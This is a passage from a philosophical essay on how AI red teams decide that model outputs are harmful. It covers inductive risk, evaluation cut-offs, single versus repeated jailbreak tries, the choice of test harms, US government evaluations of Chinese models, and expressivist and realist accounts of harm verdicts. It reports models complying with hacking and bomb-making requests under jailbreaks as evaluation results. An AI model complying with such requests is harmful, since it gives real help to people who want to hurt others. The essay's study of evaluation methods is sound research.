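| Cut-off of 10% (a miss is nine times as bad) | 100 | 10% |
| Average of the probabilities | none needed | 2% |

About 20 of the responses are probably harmful, so only the average gives a good estimate. The other two methods are poor ways to count harmful responses, though they may be sensible for deciding what to block. Inductive risk is therefore a weaker objection to a published rate than to a verdict on a single output, if the probabilities are accurate.

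Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Douglas makes the same reply, and adds that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics have never addressed it. Jeffrey did address it, though only briefly. He answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities, but he also considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

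Jeffrey seems right about belief, since someone can be 20% confident that it will rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But before a red team publishes an estimate, it has to decide whether the estimate is good enough, and a bad one could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Red teams give this kind of advice when they publish safety evaluations.

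In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute either Jeffrey or Isaac Levi. Levi objected that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only decisions about how to act presuppose value judgements. People wear seat belts without believing that they will crash, and a developer could block a reply that it believes is probably harmless. This comparison fits a filter well, because flagging a reply there means blocking it, but it fits a research paper less well, since a verdict there may simply record what the researchers believe.

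### Values in the raw data

Douglas's main objection to Jeffrey's proposal is that scientists make uncertain judgements long before they have a result to report. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Reading too many doubtful slides as clean makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while reading too many as cancerous leads to needless regulation. One of the re-examinations, sponsored by industry, helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

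Douglas argues that scientists often can't carry the uncertainty about each slide through to the final result, because they don't know how large it is. For example, studies of disease often rely on death certificates, and nobody knows exactly how often these are wrong about rare cancers.

Red teams lose information in a similar way. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study could mark a response as "unsure" and come back to it, but every response ended up labelled a success or a failure. Anyone who later uses her labels to estimate probabilities will treat her doubtful cases and her obvious ones alike. The team could easily fix this by publishing the "unsure" marks.

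Douglas accepts that values matter little to a judgement when there is hardly any doubt, or when nobody could foresee the consequences of a mistake. A flat refusal leaves hardly any doubt, and all eight evaluators that Wan and colleagues tested agreed about most responses. The argument from inductive risk applies mainly to the half-answers and doubtful instructions on which evaluators tend to disagree.

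### Direct and indirect roles

Douglas says that values are important to how scientists read a slide but do not determine their reading. She denies that scientists can therefore see whatever they want, and says that Hume's ban on deriving an "ought" from an "is" still stands. In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, she separates two roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice, and an indirect role when it only helps settle how much evidence is enough. She thinks that values may play a direct role when scientists choose what to study, but only an indirect one when they decide what their evidence shows.

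A pathologist who calls a slide clean because she dislikes regulation gives her values a direct role. A pathologist who wants stronger evidence before she reports cancer, because she thinks needless regulation does a lot of damage, gives her values an indirect role. If the tumours are obvious, the second pathologist will report them, but the first may not. On doubtful slides they could give the same answers, so an outsider may struggle to tell them apart.

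This distinction works as long as "harmful" is descriptive. If it means that somebody will get hurt, an evaluator's disapproval of drugs is no evidence that a reply about injecting them is harmful, so she shouldn't flag it for that reason. But if "harmful" partly means "bad", her view of what is bad is relevant to whether the word applies. Values then play a direct role in the verdict, which Douglas's rule for descriptive findings doesn't allow for.

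### The probability of what?

Jeffrey's proposal runs into the same problem. A probability that a bomb recipe works is about chemistry, so people with different values can use it, but a probability that a reply is "harmful" still depends on what counts as harmful. Researchers who measure a thick concept build values into its boundaries, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue about intelligence in *Unsocial Intelligence*, and putting a number on the concept doesn't remove those values.

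Suppose a classifier gives Anthropic's safer-injection replies a 50% probability of being harmful. This could mean that half of such replies lead to an injury, or that half of all annotators would object to them. It could also mean that everyone knows the replies' effects, but someone is unsure whether those effects are bad. The first two are factual estimates of different things. The third is uncertainty about values, which might remain no matter how much research is done on injuries.

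Reporting probabilities lets the red team leave readers to weigh the errors, but the team still has to choose a criterion. The team would do better to report probabilities of narrower events, such as "the method works" or "a reader would believe the story".

### A cut-off on a scale of severity

In practice, many evaluators don't produce probabilities. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o score the harmfulness of 1,040 responses from 1 to 5. Their cut-off of 3 gave an attack success rate of 4.6% (48 responses). Counting only the maximum score lowered the rate to 1.3% (13 or 14 responses), even though the responses and their scores were the same.

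The cut-off formula can't determine which of these rates is right, because a text that scores 2 may be certainly, but only slightly, harmful. The score doesn't mean that the text is probably harmless. Raising the cut-off from 3 to 5 therefore changes the criterion, because an output must be more harmful to count. The argument from inductive risk instead concerns how much evidence is enough once the criterion is fixed.

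Agreement with the human annotator also fell, from a kappa of .65 to .31, when only the maximum score counted. The lower cut-off is therefore closer to her criterion, but a team that cares only about catastrophic outputs might reasonably prefer the higher one.

Cut-offs don't always matter this much. With another prompt, the result is the average of five safety scores from 0 to 10. The success rate under this prompt stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off that Wan and colleagues tried, because most of the scores were close to 0 or 10. A team can show whether its cut-off matters by publishing the rate at several cut-offs, which requires no further testing once it has the scores.

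### One try or 392

Changing the number of tries can also change a rate without changing any verdict. A 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to people who ask once and the second to people willing to ask 392 times.

Chouldechova and colleagues found these questions mixed up in the study that used 392 tries. Its researchers reported an 89% success rate for their own method, which samples responses under many settings, and 31% for the GCG attack, for which they generated one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to testing a new treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate, which doesn't show whether the new treatment is better.

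They also found that the two counts can change independently. When they varied how random Llama 2's wording was, the single-try rate stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness. For example, suppose one request always works and another never does. The single-try rate is 50%, and so is the share of requests that work at least once. If both requests work half the time, the single-try rate is still 50%, but both will almost certainly work at least once in 49 tries.

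Which measure a red team should use depends on whom it is worried about. Somebody who wants to build a weapon needs only one good answer and may ask many times, so the chance of at least one success is more relevant. A patient will probably ask about a drug dose only once, so the single-try rate is more relevant. How often people retry is a factual question, but whether to worry more about the weapon-builder or the patient is partly a question of values.

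### Which harms to look for

The choice of test requests can matter more than any cut-off. In a hypothetical comparison, model A complies with 2% of hacking requests and gives misleading answers to 20% of political questions, while the figures for model B are 8% and 2%. On a test with 900 hacking requests and 100 political questions, A fails 3.8% of the time and B fails 7.4%, so A looks safer. With 500 of each, A fails 11% of the time and B fails 5%, so the ranking reverses even if every output is judged correctly.

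Some requests arguably shouldn't be in a safety test. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering these two wouldn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading. In some categories, including adult content, 80% to 94% of the requests succeeded on some models without any attack, which probably reflects the requests more than the models.

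In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) ask who makes these choices. They find that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful, or whether their teams are the best people to judge. Red teams often had to invent their own lists of harms while the companies were rushing to release products. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023, but most came from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that includes content moderation.

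Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, compare AI red teaming to the early days of social media. Platforms first had their own engineers and other employees judge content by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". The employees noticed some harms easily but often underestimated those faced by women and by ethnic and sexual minorities. The essay doesn't establish that AI red teams underestimate the same harms. It draws on its authors' observations, and they say that outsiders don't have enough access to commercial red teams to know which harms are neglected.

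A defender of value-free science could repeat the old reply to Rudner's predecessors that choosing what to test comes before the testing. This is a good reply for a single verdict, because whether a model gave working malware doesn't depend on why anyone asked for it. But the claim that one model is safer than another depends on which harms the test covers and how much each one counts, so the reply is weak for comparisons.

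### Testing Chinese models for propaganda

The US government's evaluations of Chinese models show how contested the choice of tests can be. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The same list includes the political finding that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one DeepSeek model echoed them in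 5% of its responses in English and 12% in Chinese.

There is a reasonable case for including the political test. A user who asks about Chinese history and gets a false answer has been misled, and may have no way of knowing it. The House Select Committee on the CCP treats this as a security problem in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), because the model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". The suspicion of censorship also has some basis, since a 2023 Chinese government directive requires AI companies to teach their models "core socialist values" (The Washington Times, 2025). CAISI tested the American models too, and reported the political result separately from the hacking results, so readers who don't care about it can ignore it.

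The main objection is that the test checks for only one government's narratives. An American model that repeated misleading claims from Washington would lose no marks, so the results can't show that American models are less prone to propaganda in general. A Chinese agency could build the opposite test, score models on "core socialist values" and probably find the American ones unsafe. The asymmetry is also part of the centre's job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the centre's new name, gives its current mandate as assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. Some of the tests in the 2025 evaluation were private, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also went well beyond the results when he said in the announcement that they show why relying on foreign AI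 is "dangerous and shortsighted".

The criterion is also less clear than it appears from the headline number. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, later in 2025, it reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers aligned with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese but 7% in English. CAISI described these as results about censorship. But a model can repeat a talking point that is true, and it can censor a topic without repeating any talking points, by refusing to discuss it. CAISI had also expanded its set of questions, and warned that the scores weren't directly comparable with those for DeepSeek.

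The two evaluations of Chinese models that CAISI published in May and July 2026 contain no test of political narratives, but the choice of tests still mattered. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set it looked about eight months behind. CAISI says it committed to its set in advance. Doing so is a good safeguard against picking tests for their results, but the tests chosen could still be the wrong ones.

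CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a similar split between two tests of a single hazard, hacking. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that CAISI had written to be openly malicious. It never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software but were not framed as openly malicious. A red team would have judged the model's safeguards fairly good if it had run only the first test, and nonexistent if it had run only the second.

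## What is a verdict if expressivism is true?

Two testers can agree on what a model wrote, what readers would do with it and how sure to be, and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Expressivists explain this by saying that calling an output harmful, in the sense that condemns it, chiefly expresses an attitude. On this view, the testers differ in what they condemn, and neither has to be missing a fact.

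Expressivists therefore don't have to explain what sort of fact an output's harmfulness could be, beyond its effects. But as Shiller notes in *A Primitive Solution to the Negation Problem*, they also give up many explanations that rely on moral claims representing the world, and have to find replacements. One of the hardest to replace is the explanation of why moral arguments are valid.

### From exclamations to norms

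A. J. Ayer defended an early version of expressivism in the 1930s. He thought moral words work rather like exclamations, so someone who calls fraud wrong expresses a feeling about fraud without adding a fact about it. He treated "hideous" and "virtue" the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if this were true of all thick words, there would be no fact about whether anyone had committed a murder. Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two testers who share all their beliefs about a model still disagree in attitude if one wants to release it and the other wants to hold it back.

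Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, explains that R. M. Hare placed moral sentences in a broad family of "prescriptive" language. Commands also belong to this family, but Hare thought that moral sentences were neither commands nor exclamations. His best-known example, retold by Plunkett and Sundell (2013) in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, is a missionary who arrives on an island of cannibals. The missionary and the cannibals both use "good" as a general term of praise, but they praise different people and actions. Similarly, a strict grader and a lenient one could both use "harmful" as a term of condemnation but apply it to different outputs.

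Modern expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard explain what a sentence means by describing the mental state of someone who thinks it. Thinking that grass is green is having a belief about grass, but thinking that fraud is wrong is a different kind of mental state. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard recalls that he first described this state as "accepting a system of norms". His basic notion is warrant. To call an action admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted, and this expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that call for admiration.

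Expressing an attitude is different from reporting it. Eriksson (1995) stresses that Gibbard doesn't treat moral judgements as disguised reports of which norms the speaker accepts. Someone who says it is raining expresses a belief, but she is talking about the weather, not herself. Similarly, a grader who calls an output harmful expresses her norms but is talking about the output.

### What "harmful" would express

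Hare thought that thick words combine a description with an attitude, and that they differ from thin words because the description is more firmly attached than the attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of laissez-faire capitalists who start to use "selfish" as praise. Other people would still understand them, but not if they called generous acts selfish. "Harmful" seems thick by this test, since a vandal who approves of harmful outputs is easier to understand than someone who calls pancake recipes harmful.

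Blackburn leaves more of the evaluation to tone and context. He points out that "frugal" is usually a compliment but becomes a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. On this view, "harmful" could be a plain description that readers take as a condemnation because it appears in a safety report. This fits "harmful to aphids" well but fits "harmful" on its own less well, since the condemnation is hard to take back.

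In "Thick Concepts and Warrant for Feelings", his half of the 1992 symposium *Morality and thick concepts* with Blackburn, Gibbard argues that thick words have too little descriptive meaning to determine what they cover. His example is "lewd", which he connects with a special feeling of censure. To call an act lewd is to say, roughly, that it goes beyond certain limits on sexual display and that doing so warrants this feeling. The word's meaning doesn't fix the limits, so people who draw them in different places can still disagree about whether something is lewd.

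A similar analysis of "harmful" would refer to limits on what a model may give its users, but it is unclear which feeling would replace the censure. Critics object that Gibbard's analysis is circular because he can identify his special feeling only as the one that lewd acts deserve. "Harmful" doesn't seem to have a feeling of its own. A tester may flag her thousandth bomb recipe without feeling anything, though Gibbard could reply that she still thinks some feeling is warranted. For red teams, it is simpler to say that the verdict expresses acceptance of a norm for action, such as a norm against giving users outputs of this kind.

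### One transcript and two norms

Gibbard also gives a way to separate the factual and normative parts of a judgement. He pairs a possible world w, a complete way the facts might be, with a complete system of norms n. A judgement's content is the set of pairs (w, n) in which it holds. Woods's *The Frege-Geach Problem* describes a later version that uses plans instead of norms, but the difference doesn't matter here.

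Suppose a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the model earnestly tries to provide them, but nobody knows whether the method works. In world w₁ it works, and in w₂ it doesn't. Under norm n₁, any earnest attempt to give the steps counts as harmful, as it does under Wan and colleagues' criterion for dangerous requests. Under n₂, only working instructions count as harmful.

| | n₁: any earnest attempt counts | n₂: only working instructions count |
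|---|---|---|
| w₁: the method works | Harmful | Harmful |
| w₂: the method fails | Harmful | Not harmful |

The verdict "harmful" is the set {(w₁, n₁), (w₂, n₁), (w₁, n₂)}. "The method works" is {(w₁, n₁), (w₁, n₂)}, the whole top row. It is purely factual because changing the norm doesn't affect whether it holds. "Any earnest attempt counts as harmful" is the whole left-hand column, so it is purely normative. The verdict depends on both the facts and the norms, so it is neither a row nor a column.

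Two testers, Ana and Ben, could disagree about this transcript in several ways. If they both accept n₂ but only Ana thinks the method works, a chemist can settle the dispute. If they agree that the method fails but Ana accepts n₁ and Ben accepts n₂, a chemist cannot settle it.

They could also agree on the verdict while disagreeing about both the norm and the facts. Suppose Ana accepts n₁ and thinks the method fails, while Ben accepts n₂ and thinks it works. Both call the output harmful. If the chemist then tells them that the method fails, Ben will withdraw his verdict and Ana won't.

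Readers can also use the table to infer a norm that a team hasn't stated. Accepting a claim means ruling out the pairs in which it doesn't hold. If a team reports that the output is harmful and the method fails, it has ruled out every pair except (w₂, n₁). If these are the only two norms under consideration, readers can tell that the team accepts n₁.

All this assumes that the facts can be described without norms. Railton (1992) doubts this in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*. Gibbard needs to separate fact from value term by term, but Railton points out that many terms, including "meaning", have both explanatory and normative uses. Gibbard, building on an observation by Saul Kripke, suggests that what "plus" means is connected to how people ought to use it. If so, even "the transcript describes how to make a bomb" isn't entirely free of norms, because it interprets the words. This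 hardly matters for a bomb recipe, since Ana and Ben read English the same way. It may matter more for a joke headline, where people can disagree about whether the text asserts anything.

### "If this output is harmful, release should wait"

A safety team might reason as follows:

1. If this output is harmful, release should wait.
2. This output is harmful.
3. So release should wait.

The argument is plainly valid, but early expressivists had trouble explaining why. Someone who asserts the second premise condemns the output, but someone who asserts the first doesn't, since she may think the output is harmless. If "harmful" means that the speaker condemns something, the word seems to change meaning between the premises. The argument would then be like one Woods mentions, which infers that Barclays is the shore of a body of water because it is a bank.

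Peter Geach and John Searle independently raised this objection in the 1960s. Philosophers call it the Frege-Geach problem because Geach credited Gottlob Frege with the distinction between a sentence's content and the act of asserting it. The problem also arises for questions and negations. Someone who asks "Is this output harmful?" isn't condemning anything, yet "this output is harmful" answers the question.

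Hare replied in 1970 that ordinary descriptive words raise the same puzzle. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "this is green", but "green" means the same in both, because "not" changes the circumstances in a regular way. Words such as "not" and "if" could affect condemnation in a similarly regular way. Schroeder thinks this answers Geach's challenge but leaves expressivists with a huge amount of work. They have to say what each of these words does to an attitude, and why the right arguments come out valid.

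Blackburn tried to do this for "if" in the 1980s. On his account, the first premise expresses disapproval of condemning the output without favouring a delay. Someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion therefore has a combination of attitudes that she herself disapproves of. But Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this account counts some invalid arguments as valid. "It is wrong to condemn this output without favouring a delay" expresses the same disapproval, so the argument should still be valid with that sentence as its first premise. It isn't, because the sentence could be true only because a tester has promised her manager to favour a delay whenever she condemns an output. Her promise would make it wrong for her to do one without the other, but it wouldn't follow that the release should wait.

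Blackburn then proposed that such sentences express commitments. Anyone who accepts the first premise is committed to either not condemning the output or favouring a delay. If she condemns it, she can keep the commitment only by favouring a delay. This avoids van Roojen's objection because the conditional no longer expresses disapproval of anyone's attitudes.

Gibbard's pairs give a neater explanation. The norms in each pair must also cover releases. The first premise rules out every pair in which the output is harmful and the release may go ahead, and the second rules out every pair in which the output isn't harmful. In all the remaining pairs, the release should wait. "Harmful" picks out the same set of pairs in both premises, so its meaning doesn't change.

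A set of pairs is a piece of mathematics, though, and an expressivist still has to say which state of mind it stands for. Nicholas Unwin showed in 1999 that this is difficult even for "not". Suppose that thinking one ought to flag an output is simply planning to flag it. Three sentences then need three different states:

| Sentence | State of mind |
|---|---|
| Ana doesn't think she ought to flag it | She has no plan to flag it |
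| Ana thinks she ought not to flag it | She plans not to flag it |
| Ana thinks it isn't the case that she ought to flag it | ? |

In the last case Ana has decided that flagging isn't required, though it may be allowed. Her decision can't just be the lack of a plan, because a grader who hasn't read the output also lacks one. Gibbard avoids this problem by considering only people who have a plan for every situation, but real graders are often undecided. Blackburn instead adds a separate attitude, tolerance, which conflicts with disapproval.

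Schroeder objects that Blackburn hasn't explained why tolerance and disapproval conflict. Two beliefs conflict when their contents are inconsistent, but tolerance and disapproval can be directed at exactly the same thing, so inconsistent contents can't explain their conflict. In *Being For* (2008), he worked out that expressivists would need a single attitude, "being for", whose conflicts always come from its contents, as with belief. "Murder is wrong" expresses being for blaming people for murder, and "murder is not wrong" expresses being for not blaming them for it. But some sentences mix evaluation and description, such as "this output is harmful and in French". To cover these, Schroeder had to treat ordinary beliefs as a kind of being for, and the theory became very complicated. He found that it also had trouble with words such as "might" and "must".

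If this were the only option, expressivism would be in serious trouble. Woods thinks it isn't the only option, because some familiar attitudes conflict by their nature, such as approving and disapproving of the same act. He concludes that Schroeder has given expressivists something more to explain without showing that they can't explain it. He also warns that their theories of language have "barely left their infancy", and that not having solved a problem yet doesn't mean they can't solve it. That seems fair. The validity of the safety team's argument is a good reason to reject Ayer's simple view, but a much weaker reason to reject Gibbard's.

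### A belief and an attitude together

Hybrid expressivists avoid most of these difficulties by holding that a moral sentence expresses both a belief and an attitude. On a simple version, "this output is harmful" expresses the belief that the output has some property G, such as giving usable help to someone who wants to hurt people, and disapproval of whatever has G. "Release should wait" likewise expresses the belief that waiting has some property R, such as preventing injuries, and approval of whatever has R. The safety team's argument then contains a valid argument that depends only on the beliefs: if the output has G, waiting has R; the output has G; so waiting has R.

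This version needs a property that everyone who uses the word has in mind, and there may not be one. Some hybrid theorists, including Michael Ridge, therefore let G vary between speakers. For Ana, G could be "earnestly attempts to give bomb-making steps", and for Ben it could be "gives steps that work". If Ana calls the output harmful and Ben says it isn't, their beliefs may both be true, so any disagreement has to be between their attitudes.

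A red team with a written criterion fits the hybrid view fairly well. The criterion specifies G, and the verdict combines a conformity claim with an endorsement of the criterion. But Woods points out that the belief now explains so much that it is unclear what remains of expressivism's original appeal. A rival theorist could hold that the verdict simply states a belief, and that listeners infer the disapproval from the conversation.

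### Repeating a test

If a verdict expresses a norm, asking several people to rescore the same outputs tests whether they share a norm and apply it consistently. Expressivists expect some disagreements to remain after people have better information and look again, and don't have to attribute them to error. Averaging the verdicts that still conflict would be a bit like averaging the missionary's list of good people with the cannibals', because the result wouldn't correspond to anyone's view of who is good.

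High agreement also doesn't guarantee that evaluators share the same norms, because different norms can lead to the same verdicts, as they did for Ana and Ben. A team could check for this by including outputs on which likely norms would lead to different verdicts, such as bomb instructions that a chemist has already found not to work.

Expressivists also have to explain verdicts from automated evaluators. An evaluator that checks responses against a list of refusal phrases doesn't disapprove of anything, so its output can't express an attitude. The condemnation has to come from the researchers who publish the result under the label "harmful". That makes them responsible for the norm built into the evaluator, even if they have never examined it.

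Such built-in norms can explain a large share of an evaluator's apparent errors. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 responses that Wan and colleagues had labelled successful attacks, and 23 of these were answers to requests for misinformation. The tool has no category for misinformation, so on most of these responses it was probably working as designed, under a different standard from theirs. Its false alarms about refusals that mention bombs are harder to explain this way, because hardly anybody would endorse a norm against naming the thing being refused.

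Red teams should therefore publish the norm behind their verdicts. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their criterion, including how much weight it gives to "instruction compliance" (whether the model did as the user asked) and to "harmful consequence" (whether the output could hurt someone). In the bomb example, n₁ gives more weight to compliance and n₂ to consequences. Readers can't tell from the word "harmful" alone which norm the team accepted. If they prefer n₂ and learn that the team accepted n₁, they know to ask how many of the flagged instructions would have worked.

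### Are audits then opinion polls?

The objection that an auditor who checks verdicts finds out only what people dislike fits relativism better than expressivism. Suppose Ana condemns an output as harmful and Ben refuses to. A relativist might say that "harmful" means "harmful by my standards", so Ana and Ben could both speak truly and wouldn't contradict each other. Dreier calls this the problem of disagreement and traces it back to G. E. Moore. Expressivists avoid it by saying that Ana and Ben are expressing attitudes, not describing their own standards. Their attitudes conflict because a team that has to decide whether to flag the output can't follow both of them.

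Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to show that expressivists are entitled to speak of moral truth and moral mistakes. According to van Roojen's *Expressivism* (2015), most contemporary expressivists are quasi-realists, in that they want an account of moral language that vindicates everyday moral practice. Many rely on a deflationary theory of truth, on which "it is true that this email is harmful" means no more than "this email is harmful", so anyone who condemns the email as harmful can also call that verdict true.

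This is not enough by itself. James Dreier imagined a sentence, "Bob is hiyo", used only to greet Bob. We could declare that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo, but "if Bob is hiyo, he's in Princeton" would still make no sense. Quasi-realists therefore need to solve the Frege-Geach problem before they can call value judgements true.

If they have one, they can explain why a verdict doesn't depend on people's opinions. In Gibbard's pairs, those opinions are part of the world w, while n is the system of norms that someone uses to judge that world. In a world where nobody minds fraud, a norm against tricking people out of their savings still condemns fraudulent emails, because the norm concerns the savings and not what people think about fraud. An auditor who accepts this norm can say that everyone in that world is mistaken about fraud.

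She can also admit that she may be mistaken. For Blackburn, this means roughly that her attitudes might change if she improved them, for example by learning more or becoming more consistent. A grader who flagged every reply about safer injection might decide, after talking to nurses, that her earlier verdicts were wrong. She would be saying more than that her tastes had changed, because she would now see her earlier attitude as the product of ignorance.

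Philosophers dispute how much of ordinary thinking about mistakes this captures. Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, discusses two objections by Steve Daskal to Gibbard's account of objectivity, and argues that a plausible account has to make sense of innocent mistakes. A grader could make one by relying on a colleague who is usually right about drug doses but is wrong this time. Her verdict may be reasonable and still be wrong, so an expressivist has to be able to criticise the verdict without criticising her for reaching it.

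The quasi-realist answer works well for most of what auditors do. Whether the bomb instructions work and whether a team followed its published norm are questions of fact, which counting opinions doesn't settle. An auditor can also argue that the norm itself is a bad one. But suppose Ana and Ben have each corrected every fault they can recognise in their own thinking, and Ana still accepts n₁ and Ben n₂. Each can say that the other is mistaken, but quasi-realism doesn't determine which of them is right. A quasi-realist will reply that this is a moral question, which people have to answer with moral reasons. Ana might argue that a model that tries to give bomb instructions now may later give ones that work, and Ben that useless instructions hurt nobody. An auditor who finds one of these arguments better has taken a side, and should say so in her certificate.

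## What is a verdict if moral realism is true?

Moral realists believe some evaluative statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If Ana and Ben have corrected every fault they can find in their own thinking and still disagree about useless bomb instructions, a realist will say that one of them may be wrong. If realism is true, testers could find out what is harmful, and a tester's verdict could be true even if everyone else on her team rejected it.

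Realists think a condemnation can also be a finding, but that doesn't make verdicts value-neutral. "This output is harmful" would still condemn the output, and whoever chose the requests and the cut-offs would still have made value judgements. Williams thought that the world guides how people apply thick words such as "cruel" but not thin ones such as "wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realists presumably think it guides both. So for a realist, a verdict of harm could be true even if "harmful" meant only "bad for someone". Realists disagree about what would make it true, and this affects how a red team could check it.

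### Harm as a natural property

Naturalists think that moral facts are natural facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), this usually means facts that scientific methods can discover. The standard simplified example is the theory that goodness is pleasure. Harm might then be pain or lost pleasure, and a neutral description could pick out the harmful outputs. But some naturalists think that goodness is a natural property that only the word "goodness" names. If harm is like that, no neutral description picks out the harmful outputs, even though harm is part of the natural world.

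In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) compares goodness to health. Healthy people share a cluster of features that tend to occur together because each helps sustain the others. Nobody can define the cluster exactly, but doctors still make discoveries about it, some surprising. Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs, including friendship, cooperation, art and control over one's own life, together with whatever helps them support one another, such as mutual respect and democracy. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these things. By extension, an output would be harmful to the extent that it tends to damage them. For example, a script for swindling pensioners costs them their savings and probably also makes them slower to trust people who want to help.

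On this view, people learn about harm partly from experience. Boyd thinks the first limited democracies put people in a position to see how morally peculiar slavery was. A red team might likewise follow what happens to users after a model's release and discover that a type of reply is harmful.

Other naturalists define the property differently. Peter Railton holds that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, so a reply would harm her if it set back that good. David Brink stresses that someone can recognise a moral fact and not care about it. A vandal could therefore agree that an output is harmful and send it anyway.

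Gilbert Harman objected that moral facts don't explain anything we observe. Cline retells his two examples in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has gone by, and the proton helps explain what she saw. Jane sees Albert set fire to a cat and judges that this is wrong. Harman thought that Jane's moral sensibility and her beliefs about what Albert was doing fully explain her judgement, whether or not the act was wrong. Similarly, a tester's training and her reading of the transcript seem enough to explain why she calls a bomb recipe harmful.

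Nicholas Sturgeon replied that if the act hadn't been wrong, Jane wouldn't have thought it was. To imagine it not being wrong, we have to imagine Albert doing something else, and then Jane would have judged differently. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Sturgeon also thought that moral facts explain events, as when we say that Hitler instigated the Holocaust because he was morally depraved. His depravity consisted in the beliefs and desires that led him to do it, so it doesn't compete with them as an explanation. Similarly, the harmfulness of an AI's reply might explain an overdose, because that harmfulness consists partly in recommending too high a dose of a drug.

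Sturgeon's reply shows that moral facts could explain some things if there are any, but it doesn't help anyone identify them. A moderator who thinks all swearing is harmful could also say that she wouldn't have flagged a comment if it hadn't been harmful, since it then wouldn't have contained a swear word.

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons raise another objection, about meaning. Boyd thinks that "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word over time, as "water" refers to H2O. Suppose that violations of rights regulate another society's use of "harmful", while lost well-being regulates ours. On Boyd's theory, the two societies would be talking about different things. Yet if one called a scathing but accurate restaurant review harmful and the other denied it, they would seem to be disagreeing. Boyd responds to moral diversity by arguing that people with very different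 ideas of goodness may still be responding to a single property. This is plausible for real societies, whose members have similar needs, but it doesn't deal with the imagined one.

### A trained eye for harm

McDowell compares values to colours. A tomato is red, roughly, because it is disposed to look red to us in suitable light. Its colour is a real feature of it, although we can't explain what redness is without mentioning how things look. *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent* (Cuneo 2001) summarises the parallel proposal that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents.

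*Response to Dan López de Sa* (McDowell, 2006) distinguishes values from colours because a value has to merit a response, while a colour only has to cause one. On this view, "harmful" picks out outputs that merit condemnation, and someone with the right upbringing and experience can see that they do. Graders in a hurry might flag every copy of a fraudulent email, including one in a crime novel. A poll of their reactions would show how they respond to the novel, but not whether it merits that response.

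J. L. Mackie thought objective values were too "queer" to exist, because recognising one would have to motivate people, and nothing else in the world is like that. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that on one interpretation McDowell vindicates realism but doesn't answer Mackie, and on the other he answers Mackie but puts realism at risk. McDowell replies that values need to motivate only people who can recognise them. Some of us might have lacked this ability, but that doesn't threaten values, just as the possibility that we could all have been colour-blind doesn't threaten colours.

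This raises the question of who the appropriate agents are. If only people with a trained sensibility can see harm, a moderation team can dismiss its critics as unable to see it. Blackburn and McDowell have long argued about this kind of theory. According to *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (2005), Blackburn regards a moral judgement as a stable concern, a state that expresses a goal, while McDowell thinks that it also represents how things are. The complacency in the title is a fair worry, since a film censor with thirty years' experience may be too sure of his ability to spot indecency.

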